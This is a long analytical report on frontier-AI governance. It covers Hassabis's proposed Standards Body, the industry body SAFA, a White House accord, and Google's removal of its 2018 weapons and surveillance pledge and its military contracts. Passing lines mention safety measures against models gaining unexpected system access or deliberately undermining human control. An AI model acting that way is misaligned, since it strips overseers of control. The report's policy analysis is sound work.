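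SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, studied FINRA's use of a new power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year. SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory cases and links to expelled firms. SLCG's clients include people who sue brokers, so it may label firms too readily, but it is hard to explain why FINRA labeled none if the label was meant to be used.

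In one respect, the Standards Body would be at greater risk of capture than FINRA, because it would depend on a handful of laboratories for its money, early tests and probably many of its staff, while FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms and does not depend on any one of them. Hassabis's independent majority would give some protection, though perhaps not much, since public members already outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Secret tests would help more, because a laboratory could not shape questions it had never seen. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* ended with the question of whether a body that the laboratories funded could ever tell them to stop. The body might find that easier when all the laboratories feared the same danger than when a single company had an important launch to protect.

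Companies can also capture a regulator by persuading it to burden their rivals. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argued that exempting the weaker models of start-ups and universities avoids this accusation. But a small company that trained a frontier model would face the same tests as Google with far fewer people to handle them, and a developer of open models might be unable to meet requirements that suited closed products. Much would depend on how many open-source representatives sat on the board, which Hassabis left undecided.

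### A retreat from international control, or a first step?

Hassabis's call in the essay for "bringing the best minds together" echoes his earlier descriptions of a CERN for AI. He did not mention CERN or the IAEA, however, and under his proposal the companies would keep building AGI separately.

| | Standards Body | CERN model | IAEA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founds it | The United States | Member states, by treaty | Member states, by treaty |
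| Who may join | Any organisation whose model meets the benchmarks comes under it. Hassabis gives other governments no seat | States. Hassabis has not named the members | States, including rivals |
| What it checks | Finished frontier models, before release | Nothing. Members do the research together | States' declarations, by inspection |
| What happens on failure | At first nothing. Later, the developer may not deploy the model in the United States | There is no test to fail | The board reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
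| Military use | Hassabis does not discuss it | CERN does no military work, but its members may | The IAEA's assistance must not serve a military purpose, but some members keep nuclear weapons |

Hassabis's proposed tests would cover threats to national security, but he does not say whether they would apply to models built for armed forces. Kahn noticed that a state developing a powerful model for its own military would not need access to American customers, so it would have nothing to fear from losing it, even though the model could endanger people everywhere. Hassabis also does not say whether an American company would have to submit a special version that it built for the Pentagon.

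The essay can reasonably be called a retreat from international governance. In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios that governance "has to be international". Seventeen months later he asked the US government to found a body whose standards would apply to every country's frontier models. A Chinese or French laboratory would have to pass an American test to sell its models in the United States, and its government would have no vote on what the test covered. The Next Web reported that he and Amodei had also called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit the month before, so the emphasis on American leadership was not incidental.

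Hassabis's own words support the opposite reading. He asked the United States to "take the first step", hoped that its effort would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards", and wrote of "a shared global framework". ITPro's summary was that he thought only the United States was up to the task. That goes further than his essay, which called the country "well positioned" because of its economic and technical strength.

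In August, reports of an IAEA-inspired plan seemed to strengthen this second reading. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported on 14 August that Hassabis, talking to his peers, had compared "the body's eventual international role" with the IAEA's. A Chinese report a day earlier, 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), credited the story to the Wall Street Journal, which had relied on people familiar with the talks. According to this account, Hassabis had discussed his plan early in the summer with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, a senior technology adviser to President Trump.

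The Journal's report concerned the same Standards Body, not a second, more international proposal. In the Chinese retelling, Hassabis compares the body itself with the IAEA, whereas Cyprus Mail says he compared only a role it might one day have. Cyprus Mail's version fits the essay better, since nothing in the essay resembles IAEA inspections. The comparison is some evidence that he had not dropped the idea of an international body, but it comes from unnamed people describing private conversations. Hassabis did not respond to the Journal's request for comment.

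Hassabis probably intended his proposal as a first step toward an international body, but the essay sets out a design only for the American one. He outlined how voluntary testing would become compulsory in the United States. On the international step, he said only that he hoped the American body would "spur" other countries to reach a consensus. He described no treaty, no seats for foreign governments and no point at which the United States would give up control.

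American standards could still spread without a treaty. Kahn compared the Standards Body with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries rely on when judging drug safety. Companies might build every model to pass the American tests so that they could keep their American customers, and governments with no testers of their own might accept the results. The body would then have international reach, which is easier to achieve than international control, but other countries would depend on tests they had not agreed to.

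### Who supported it and who did not

Most of Hassabis's competitors reacted warmly to the proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "this is a thoughtful proposal from Demis", according to Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'*. Kahn reported that Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall" and "certainly a good starting point for discussions". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman also endorsed it, but none of the four promised in these statements to submit a model.

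The main laboratories were already close to agreement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. They differed over who should hold the power. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block unsafe models, while Hassabis preferred a body one step removed from the government. Hassabis said he had discussed his plan with Amodei and thought the two ideas "very compatible".

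Some outsiders thought the proposal offered the companies too much. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" and would lead to conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the plan self-serving. Their criticism applies best to the voluntary phase. A compulsory test under federal oversight would not be self-regulation in the ordinary sense, but Hassabis did not guarantee that the United States would ever reach that stage.

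The Trump administration was divided. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, usually opposed technology regulation but saw merit in the plan and preferred it to direct government control. Within a week, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for a body under the SEC and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The effort then stalled. According to 李's summary of a report by The Information, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, officials had gone as far as drafting an executive order when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

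Zuckerberg objected on principle as well as out of self-interest. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta believes each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no private or public body overseeing them all. In August the administration introduced a voluntary review of new models, also up to 30 days before release, but did not publish the criteria or procedure. This review resembles the first phase of Hassabis's scheme but lacks the independent board and public standards.

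After an international meeting in June, China called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, ITPro reported. The report did not link this call to Hassabis's essay, so it may not have been a reply to him. In July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should develop AI together and that no single country should dominate it. He offered Chinese technology and training to developing countries, and China was promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

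Xi's offer would serve China's interests, just as an American body would serve those of the United States. But it shows the difficulty in Hassabis's plan, which is that China is unlikely to accept American tests as a neutral starting point. China had also just become harder to ignore, because in the same week as Xi's speech the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. The Standards Body could claim authority over such a model wherever it was made, but its only penalty would be exclusion from the US market. Moonshot could still improve the model and sell it elsewhere.

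### From September to December 2026

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that called for a slowdown and set out a three-part plan. He committed Anthropic to the first part unilaterally, promising outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees'. Hassabis replied the same day that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed work, and presented his Standards Body as a response to the same concern. His post did not commit Google to admitting evaluators or slowing down.

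Google's own statements were more general. When the Wall Street Journal asked about Hassabis's plan in August, a spokesperson said the company considered the safety of advanced models vital to society and thought Hassabis especially well placed to advance it, but did not endorse the plan itself.

Google joined private talks about creating a body like the one Hassabis proposed. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). People familiar with the talks told CNN that Hassabis's essay had prompted the discussions, which would continue with or without the Trump administration.

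Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, explain how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself. They were considering several former officials for its leadership, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, but had not yet approached all of them.

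Without federal oversight, SAFA would be weaker than the body Hassabis proposed. Industry would fund it, as it funds FINRA, but no equivalent of the SEC would approve its rules, and it would have no legal power to keep a failed model off the market. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside its first round of assessments. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the laboratories had first wanted federal oversight. They may have had little choice but to proceed without it, since the White House had told them to start alone.

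Google separately signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, alongside Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed dates for parts of the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will check that models do not gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal controls in place, and an independent board committee should aim to have met to review compliance.

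The accord goes further than Hassabis's essay in one respect, because its controls would apply to models still inside the laboratory, where the summer's worst incident began. It is much less demanding in other ways. Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor depends more on a single client than FINRA does on any one broker. The agreed milestones don't include a common test that a model must pass before release or a way to coordinate a slowdown.

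Others were still asking for compulsory rules, but none of their proposals was yet law. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Amodei called on 30 November for government-approved tests and outside audits that could block a model. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November a member of Congress published a revised bill on frontier AI, and California proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories.

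As of early December 2026, neither the Standards Body nor SAFA appears to be operating. Hassabis had wanted the Standards Body running by the end of the year. SAFA might still open by then or soon after, but it could not bar a model from the US market unless Congress or a federal agency gave its tests legal force.

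## Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, and its removal

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly made Google agree not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The contract does not appear to be public, so the evidence comes from people who described the condition later. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) calls it "an explicit promise", but Turner was a research scientist who joined after the sale and had no part in it. In April 2025, Perrigo told Hassabis that he had signed a contract with this condition. Hassabis denied having compromised but did not dispute that the contract existed. His answer makes it likely that Google accepted some such condition, but does not establish the wording.

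A ban on all military purposes would have been stricter than any promise Google made afterwards, since it would have excluded even software for scheduling an army's hospital appointments. It would also have been hard to enforce, because once Google owned DeepMind, the founders could protest or resign, but no outsider could hold Google to the agreement. According to Turner, Hassabis later tried and failed to negotiate a separate legal structure for DeepMind. The 2023 merger with Google Brain then made it hard to tell which technology was DeepMind's.

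### The autonomous-weapons pledge of July 2018

DeepMind's founders made a second promise in public. On 18 July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced its Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. DeepMind had signed as an organisation and Hassabis as an individual, along with more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 other people. DeepMind's other two co-founders, Legg and Suleyman, had also signed, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Turner also found Jeff Dean, then at Google Brain, among the signatories.

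These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Signatories agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". They argued that other people, or nobody, would be culpable for a machine's decision to kill, and that the weapons would destabilise every country. They called on governments to pass laws against the weapons and, until such laws existed, promised to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. At the time, 26 countries, including China, supported some kind of ban, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). By signing, Hassabis asked for international rules on one use of AI and accepted a limit on his own conduct, five years before he brought up CERN and the IAEA.

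The promise binds only the people and organisations that signed it, and only morally, because it has no inspector or penalty. It has no expiry date. DeepMind signed it, but Google did not. Signatories can still work on a weapon whose operator approves each strike, and on intelligence analysis or surveillance.

The word "support" is harder to interpret. A laboratory might sell a general-purpose model to an army, which then builds it into an autonomous weapon. Turner thought that a signatory could not stay at a company that allowed this. A signatory might reply that selling a general tool does not mean supporting every use of it. But in classified work, a supplier may be unable to see how an army uses its model, and so cannot know whether it is keeping the promise.

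### Project Maven

Google's pledge came out of a dispute over its contract for Project Maven. Google applied its computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, to footage from US military drones. AI and Faith put the contract's value at $9 million, though other reports gave higher figures. According to the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*, employees objected because they feared the project was a first step towards using AI to kill.

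More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to Pichai that said, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," according to Digital Trends. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the petition circulated in April and asked Pichai to cancel the project, and that dozens of employees resigned in May. Around the beginning of June, Google said it would not renew the contract, according to AFP's report *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google could still finish the work under the existing contract.

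On 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles. He set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and building in privacy, and listed four "AI applications we will not pursue". He called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

It isn't clear that these standards would have stopped Maven. They excluded technology whose main purpose was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage injures nobody by itself, and Google could have argued that a human analyst would review the labels before any strike. Its critics could have answered that finding a target is a large part of attacking it. Google had already decided to let the contract lapse, so it never had to say whether the standards ruled out this kind of work.

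### What each clause ruled out

The table sets the four clauses of 2018 beside the nearest wording in the version that replaced them in February 2025.

| What Google would not "design or deploy" in 2018 | What it could still do | Nearest wording in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm" | Build risky AI if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and it added safety constraints | Google develops AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
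| Weapons, and other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to | Work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue | None |
| Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Supply surveillance technology that stays within those norms | None specific to surveillance, only a general commitment to promote privacy and security |
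| Technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Supply technology with a lawful purpose, even if a customer might misuse it | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with those same principles |

Google kept the clause on overall harm almost intact, because it had always involved weighing benefits against risks. In 2018 Pichai had also put nearly the same test in the first of his seven objectives. In 2025 Google moved the clause under the heading "Bold innovation".

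Only the weapons clause mentioned weapons, and it applied whether or not a weapon was lawful. International law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers in war, so a missile guidance system can comply with it. Without the weapons clause, Google can build such a system and still truthfully say that it respects international law.

The 2018 clause did not ban military customers. Pichai wrote that Google would continue its work with governments and the military in many other areas and "actively look for more ways" to help them. The company joined the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022, while the pledge was still in force. A general-purpose model such as Gemini would probably have passed the "principal purpose" test, since its main purpose is not to injure anyone. The word "implementation" might have applied to Gemini if a customer had built it into a weapon. Google therefore did not need to delete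 the clause to sell Gemini for military office work, but it would have had difficulty reconciling the clause with a model that helped select targets.

The surveillance clause was narrower than many summaries suggest. Google promised to avoid only surveillance that broke "internationally accepted norms", and it never defined those norms. Governments disagree about how much they may spy on foreigners, for example, so Google could have argued that a good deal of intelligence work complied. But norms can be stricter than law. If a government collected data on millions of people under a domestic statute, the clause gave employees grounds to object even if the company's lawyers found nothing illegal.

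In 2018 Google pledged not to build technology whose purpose violated international law or human rights. Its 2025 *AI Principles* replaced that pledge with a commitment to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with international law, human rights, social responsibility and "user goals". If the user is a defence ministry, its goals may conflict with the others, and Google does not rank them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because a reviewer could still cite it to oppose a plainly unlawful project, though it would be less useful against one whose legality was disputed.

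### "Appropriate human oversight"

This phrase resembles one from 2018, when one of Pichai's seven objectives was that Google's AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". That requirement originally stood beside the ban on weapons. In 2025 Google dropped the ban and kept the requirement in weaker form, because an overseer may only watch a system and step in when something goes wrong, whereas someone who directs and controls it decides what it does.

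Google does not say who decides what is appropriate. The overseer could be a Google engineer who checks a model before release, an officer who approves each strike, or a commander who approves a type of target in the morning and lets the system find examples all day. Humans decide far more in some of these arrangements than in others, but a company could call any of them appropriate. This matters in practice because, as Turner notes, the same word qualifies the passage on autonomous weapons in the Pentagon agreement of April 2026.

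### Who judged the cases

In 2018 Pichai wrote that Google would go ahead with a risky technology "only where we believe" that the benefits were large enough, which left the decision to the company. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) covered how such decisions were made in a chapter on internal governance. No outside body could hear a complaint or overrule Google's interpretation.

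Pichai listed four factors that Google would consider when a technology had several uses: how closely it was related to a harmful use, whether it was unique or widely available, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something specially for the customer. In February 2025 Google again said it would consider whether a project needed "bespoke" research or relied on general-purpose technology. The distinction made sense when an army that wanted to analyse drone footage had to commission software for the job. It now favours the sale of frontier models, which are general-purpose by design and can do work that once required a special system.

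The pledge still had some effect, mainly because it was public. Turner credits it with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) conceded that it was unclear how far Google had followed the principles, but noted that employees could at least cite them when objecting to a project. An employee who objects to a military contract today has to argue that its risks outweigh its benefits, and executives can simply disagree.

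Google had warned that the list might change. In his June 2018 post, Pichai wrote of "a willingness to adapt our approach", and a later copy of the list on one of Google's developer sites added "this list may evolve" after the four clauses. These warnings weaken the charge that Google broke a permanent promise. But readers could reasonably have expected Google to change the list one clause at a time and explain each change.

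### The removal

The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), but was gone by 4 February. That day Manyika and Hassabis published Google's *Responsible AI*, a post whose full title described it as covering the company's 2024 report and ongoing work. They wrote that Google was "updating" its principles around three tenets, which were bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress, but did not say that it had deleted anything.

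Journalists found the deletion by comparing versions of the page. When they asked about it, one Google spokesperson declined to answer the Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance, and another sent Bloomberg the blog post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February. Their *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) complained that the post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments". They asked why Google had removed the limits, whether it was developing anything that could be considered a weapon, and how it would carry out the new commitment to human oversight. They also asked whether it would consult workers and affected communities before starting any project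 that conflicted with the 2018 text. They wanted answers by 7 March, but Google does not appear to have published any.

On the same day as the post, Google tightened its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers dangerous abilities in its most advanced models. The new version added recommendations for protecting models from theft, a procedure for preventing misuse, and measures against systems that deliberately undermine human control. These risks are similar to those Hassabis wants international bodies to address. Google was becoming stricter about criminal misuse and about models acting on their own while removing limits on what it would build for governments.

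### Testing the reasons

Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the deleted clauses or explain how their reasons applied to each one. They began by writing that AI had been a "niche research topic" and was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet.

This does point to a weakness in the old list. A ban on applications works well for a company that builds a separate system for each job, because the company knows what each system is for. But the same copy of a general-purpose model can draft letters and sort intelligence reports, so Google might have had to monitor every customer to be sure that nobody was using it in a weapon.

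But Google could have solved the problem by narrowing the clause to a promise not to develop weapons itself, and dealing with customers' uses in its contracts. In the post, Manyika and Hassabis mentioned Google's existing terms of use, which prohibit illegal activity. The growth of general-purpose AI explains why Google might redraft the weapons clause, but not why it would stop promising to refuse contracts to design weapons.

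They also argued that companies could now look to common standards, since the G7 group of rich democracies, the International Organization for Standardization and individual countries had published frameworks for safe AI. Google based its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) on a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which the report summarised in four steps as govern, map, measure and manage. A company can follow all four steps while building a weapon, because they describe how to handle risk and do not list projects to refuse. These standards could replace some of Google's seven old objectives, such as testing for safety, but not the pledge.

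Manyika and Hassabis also wrote of a "global competition taking place for AI leadership within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, made a similar point to staff that month. "A lot has changed since 2018," he said, according to HR Grapevine (2025), and he thought it was good for society that Google had a role in those conversations.

According to *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, Google's competitors Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all relaxed their restrictions on military use in 2024. A company that kept a broad ban risked losing government customers to them. But a narrower ban was possible, since Anthropic supplied the Pentagon under a contract that excluded lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of the kind Google's old clauses might have covered. The Pentagon threatened to punish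 Anthropic for keeping those limits in February 2026, but Google could not have been responding to that threat when it deleted its own list a year earlier.

The last reason was that Manyika and Hassabis believed democracies should lead in AI, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", and that companies which shared those values should help to create AI that "supports national security". Of their reasons, this comes closest to explaining why Google would give up the weapons clause, because national security sometimes depends on weapons. A company that thinks democracies must be able to defend themselves may feel uncomfortable leaving weapons work to others.

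The argument would justify an exception for democracies, but Google did not write one. The limit to democracies, which makes the argument persuasive, appears only in the post. The 2025 AI Principles mention neither democracies nor national security. Nothing in them prevents Google from building a weapon for an authoritarian government, although export law and the company's own interests might.

None of these reasons explains the removal of the surveillance clause. A company committed to freedom and human rights has no obvious need to drop a promise to avoid surveillance that violates accepted norms. If Google found the phrase "accepted norms" too vague to apply, it could have defined it. More probably, Google wanted to judge each project without a public list that staff and campaigners could quote against it. That would explain why it removed all four clauses together, and Google had learned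 from Maven how much trouble employee opposition could cause. But no published document confirms this motive.

The timing suggested another motive to some observers. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. That month, HR Grapevine reported, Google said it was changing its diversity programmes partly because of Trump's executive orders, which applied to federal contractors. Google gave no such explanation for changing the AI Principles, and no order required contractors to be willing to build weapons. The new administration may have made the change easier or more profitable, but the dates alone don't show that it caused the change.

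### Critics and defenders

Human rights organisations condemned the change within two days. Human Rights Watch argued that AI used in war often relies on incomplete or faulty data, which puts civilians at greater risk, and that using AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for a decision to attack. It expected a "race to the bottom" among companies. It also wrote that Google had ruled out AI whose primary purpose was surveillance. This overstated the old promise, which covered only surveillance that broke accepted norms, but the mistake does not affect its criticism of the weapons clause's removal.

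In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), Matt Mahmoudi, the organisation's researcher on AI and human rights, said that Google could now sell products that powered mass surveillance, or software that generates targets to speed up the decision to kill. He also mentioned drones for "signature strikes", in which an armed force attacks people because their behaviour fits a pattern, without necessarily knowing who they are. He was describing what the new text permitted, and did not claim that Google was selling such systems. Amnesty asked Google to restore its commitment.

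The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, accused Google of breaking a promise. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) noted that Trump had just overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, so Google was weakening its rules while the government was withdrawing some of its own. This is a good reply to the claim that common standards had made the pledge unnecessary, because the standards Google cited were mostly voluntary and the overturned order had been one of the more forceful US measures.

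Those who defend the change usually begin with the war in Ukraine. British MPs argued in January 2025 that the war had shown that AI "offers serious military advantage on the battlefield", the BBC reported. Emma Lewell-Buck, who had chaired their inquiry, expected AI to change defence "from the back office to the frontline". Private companies build the most capable models, and defenders argue that if those companies refuse to help, democratic armies will have to fight with worse technology against enemies whose suppliers have no such scruples. Hassabis told Perrigo that the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted.

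Even if all of this is true, Google may not have needed to delete the list. If Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were already willing to supply democratic governments, those governments did not depend on Google alone. They would still gain from another supplier, since more choice would lower prices and make it harder for any one company to dictate terms. Turner accepts the argument about democracies for the sake of argument, but replies that Google could have supplied AI for the uses it thought right, such as missile defence, and ruled out others in writing.

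Defenders of the removal could answer that elected governments should decide which weapons a democracy needs, not companies run by unelected executives such as Pichai. A supplier that withdraws its product during a war could also lead to deaths. This is a serious argument against letting a company veto military operations, but a weaker one against a company stating in advance what it will not build, because a government that knows the limits can hire another supplier.

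Critics and defenders disagree most deeply about whether better AI makes war less harmful to civilians. A more accurate system might help a careful army avoid hitting a school, but it might also help an army approve many more attacks in a day, with less time to check each one, which is the danger Amnesty had in mind. The result would depend on soldiers' rules for using the system, and a company that supplies general-purpose models has little control over those rules.

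Human Rights Watch and Amnesty both concluded that governments should pass binding laws, because a company can cancel a voluntary promise at any time. Anna Bacciarelli, an AI researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the BBC that Google's "unilateral" decision showed this. Hassabis also wants rules that a company cannot change on its own, but his July 2026 proposal leaves out military use of AI, which the critics want the law to cover.

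### What Google's 2026 report adds

A year later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) said the company had updated the AI Principles "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". It did not explain the deleted clauses further or describe how Google judges military work.

The report gives more detail about who makes decisions. In the 2025 edition, Google wrote only that "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" decided on launches. In the new report, it named a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves the release of models, and described separate expert reviews for products built on them. These reviews take place before a launch, and it is unclear whether anyone must review a model already approved for public release again when Google Cloud sells it to an army.

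Google also described an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on the long-term risks of AGI and on "progressing alignment on national and international standards". It gives board members a regular forum for the kind of questions Hassabis raises in public. Google did not say whether the council also discusses defence contracts.

After a launch, Google examines usage logs, user feedback and reports from outside partners, which it described as a way to detect misuse of its consumer products. Google may be unable to see the logs on a classified network, so it could not use the same method to find out whether an army was using Gemini to choose targets.

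Google's reviewers can still reject a weapons project without a written ban. In the month the report appeared, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg referred to an internal ethics review before the withdrawal. The public learned of the review only because someone showed those records to journalists. An outsider could have predicted from the 2018 pledge that Google would refuse to build an armed swarm, but not from the 2025 wording, which was still in place when ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles* captured the page on 24 September 2026.

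## Google's military and security contracts

Google had military customers while its 2018 pledge was in force. It first rented them computing power, then supplied Gemini for their office work, and in April 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Critics of the 2026 agreement complain that Google cannot control what the customer does. Google had accepted a similar lack of control in Israel five years earlier.

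### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud services to its public sector and armed forces, in a project worth more than $1 billion. The companies would set up sites in Israel to keep the data in the country, according to Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021). The government had signed the contract by late May, Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services* (2021) reported.

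In December 2020, before Google bid for Israel's Project Nimbus contract, one of its lawyers, Edward du Boulay, told executives that winning would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", and that the government could then change it unilaterally. The Intercept revealed his email in *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

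The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report from the following month, in which Google estimated that the Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, partly from banks and private companies. Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service, and no right to restrict what the defence ministry or the security agency put on it. A consultancy hired by Google advised it to withhold machine-learning tools from the Israeli military, but Google later offered its full range of AI tools to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. According to a second internal report, Israel could extend the contract up to 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

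Google has said publicly that Israeli ministries agree to its terms of service and that the contract is "not directed at" classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. An Israeli government overview of the contract contradicts the first claim. The Intercept found that the overview lists "Adjusted Terms of Service" as the only terms that apply and lets the government make "any use" of any service in the supplier's catalogue. Israel keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which of Google's usual prohibitions still apply. The second claim is harder to disprove because it concerns the contract's purpose rather than the uses it permits.

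A later investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, which The Wire republished, drew on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The reporters found that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks the companies' terms of service.

Israel also required its leading arms makers to use the two companies' cloud services. Asked how this fitted with its statements about weapons, Google replied that it would not "design or deploy AI applications as weapons or weapons systems", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The reply closely follows the wording of the 2018 pledge, which allowed Google to rent computing power to a missile manufacturer as long as Google did not design the missiles itself.

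These documents establish what Israel is permitted to do with Google's services, but they do not connect a particular AI tool with a particular attack. An independent audit might have found more, but in 2025 Alphabet's board advised shareholders to vote against one. As The Intercept pointed out, the board cited Google's AI Principles as a reason no further oversight was needed, a few months after Google had removed the principles' limits on weapons and surveillance.

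### Computing power for the Pentagon

In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the department's announcement, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022). The four companies share the $9 billion programme, which covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). Google was therefore eligible to handle classified military data more than two years before it gave up the pledge.

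The Pentagon sorts its networks by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive information that is not secret, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. In May 2025 Google Cloud said that two of its products had authorisation for Level 6, including an air-gapped appliance (a machine with no connection to outside networks). It added that customers could run Gemini at that level and at top secret, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Such an authorisation certifies only that equipment can hold secret data safely. Google and the Pentagon negotiated the model's permitted uses almost a year later.

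### The 2025 award and Gemini for office work

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That figure is a spending limit and does not show what Google has earned. The companies were to develop AI agents for "a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025), and the office's head, Doug Matty, listed the "warfighting domain" alongside intelligence and business systems.

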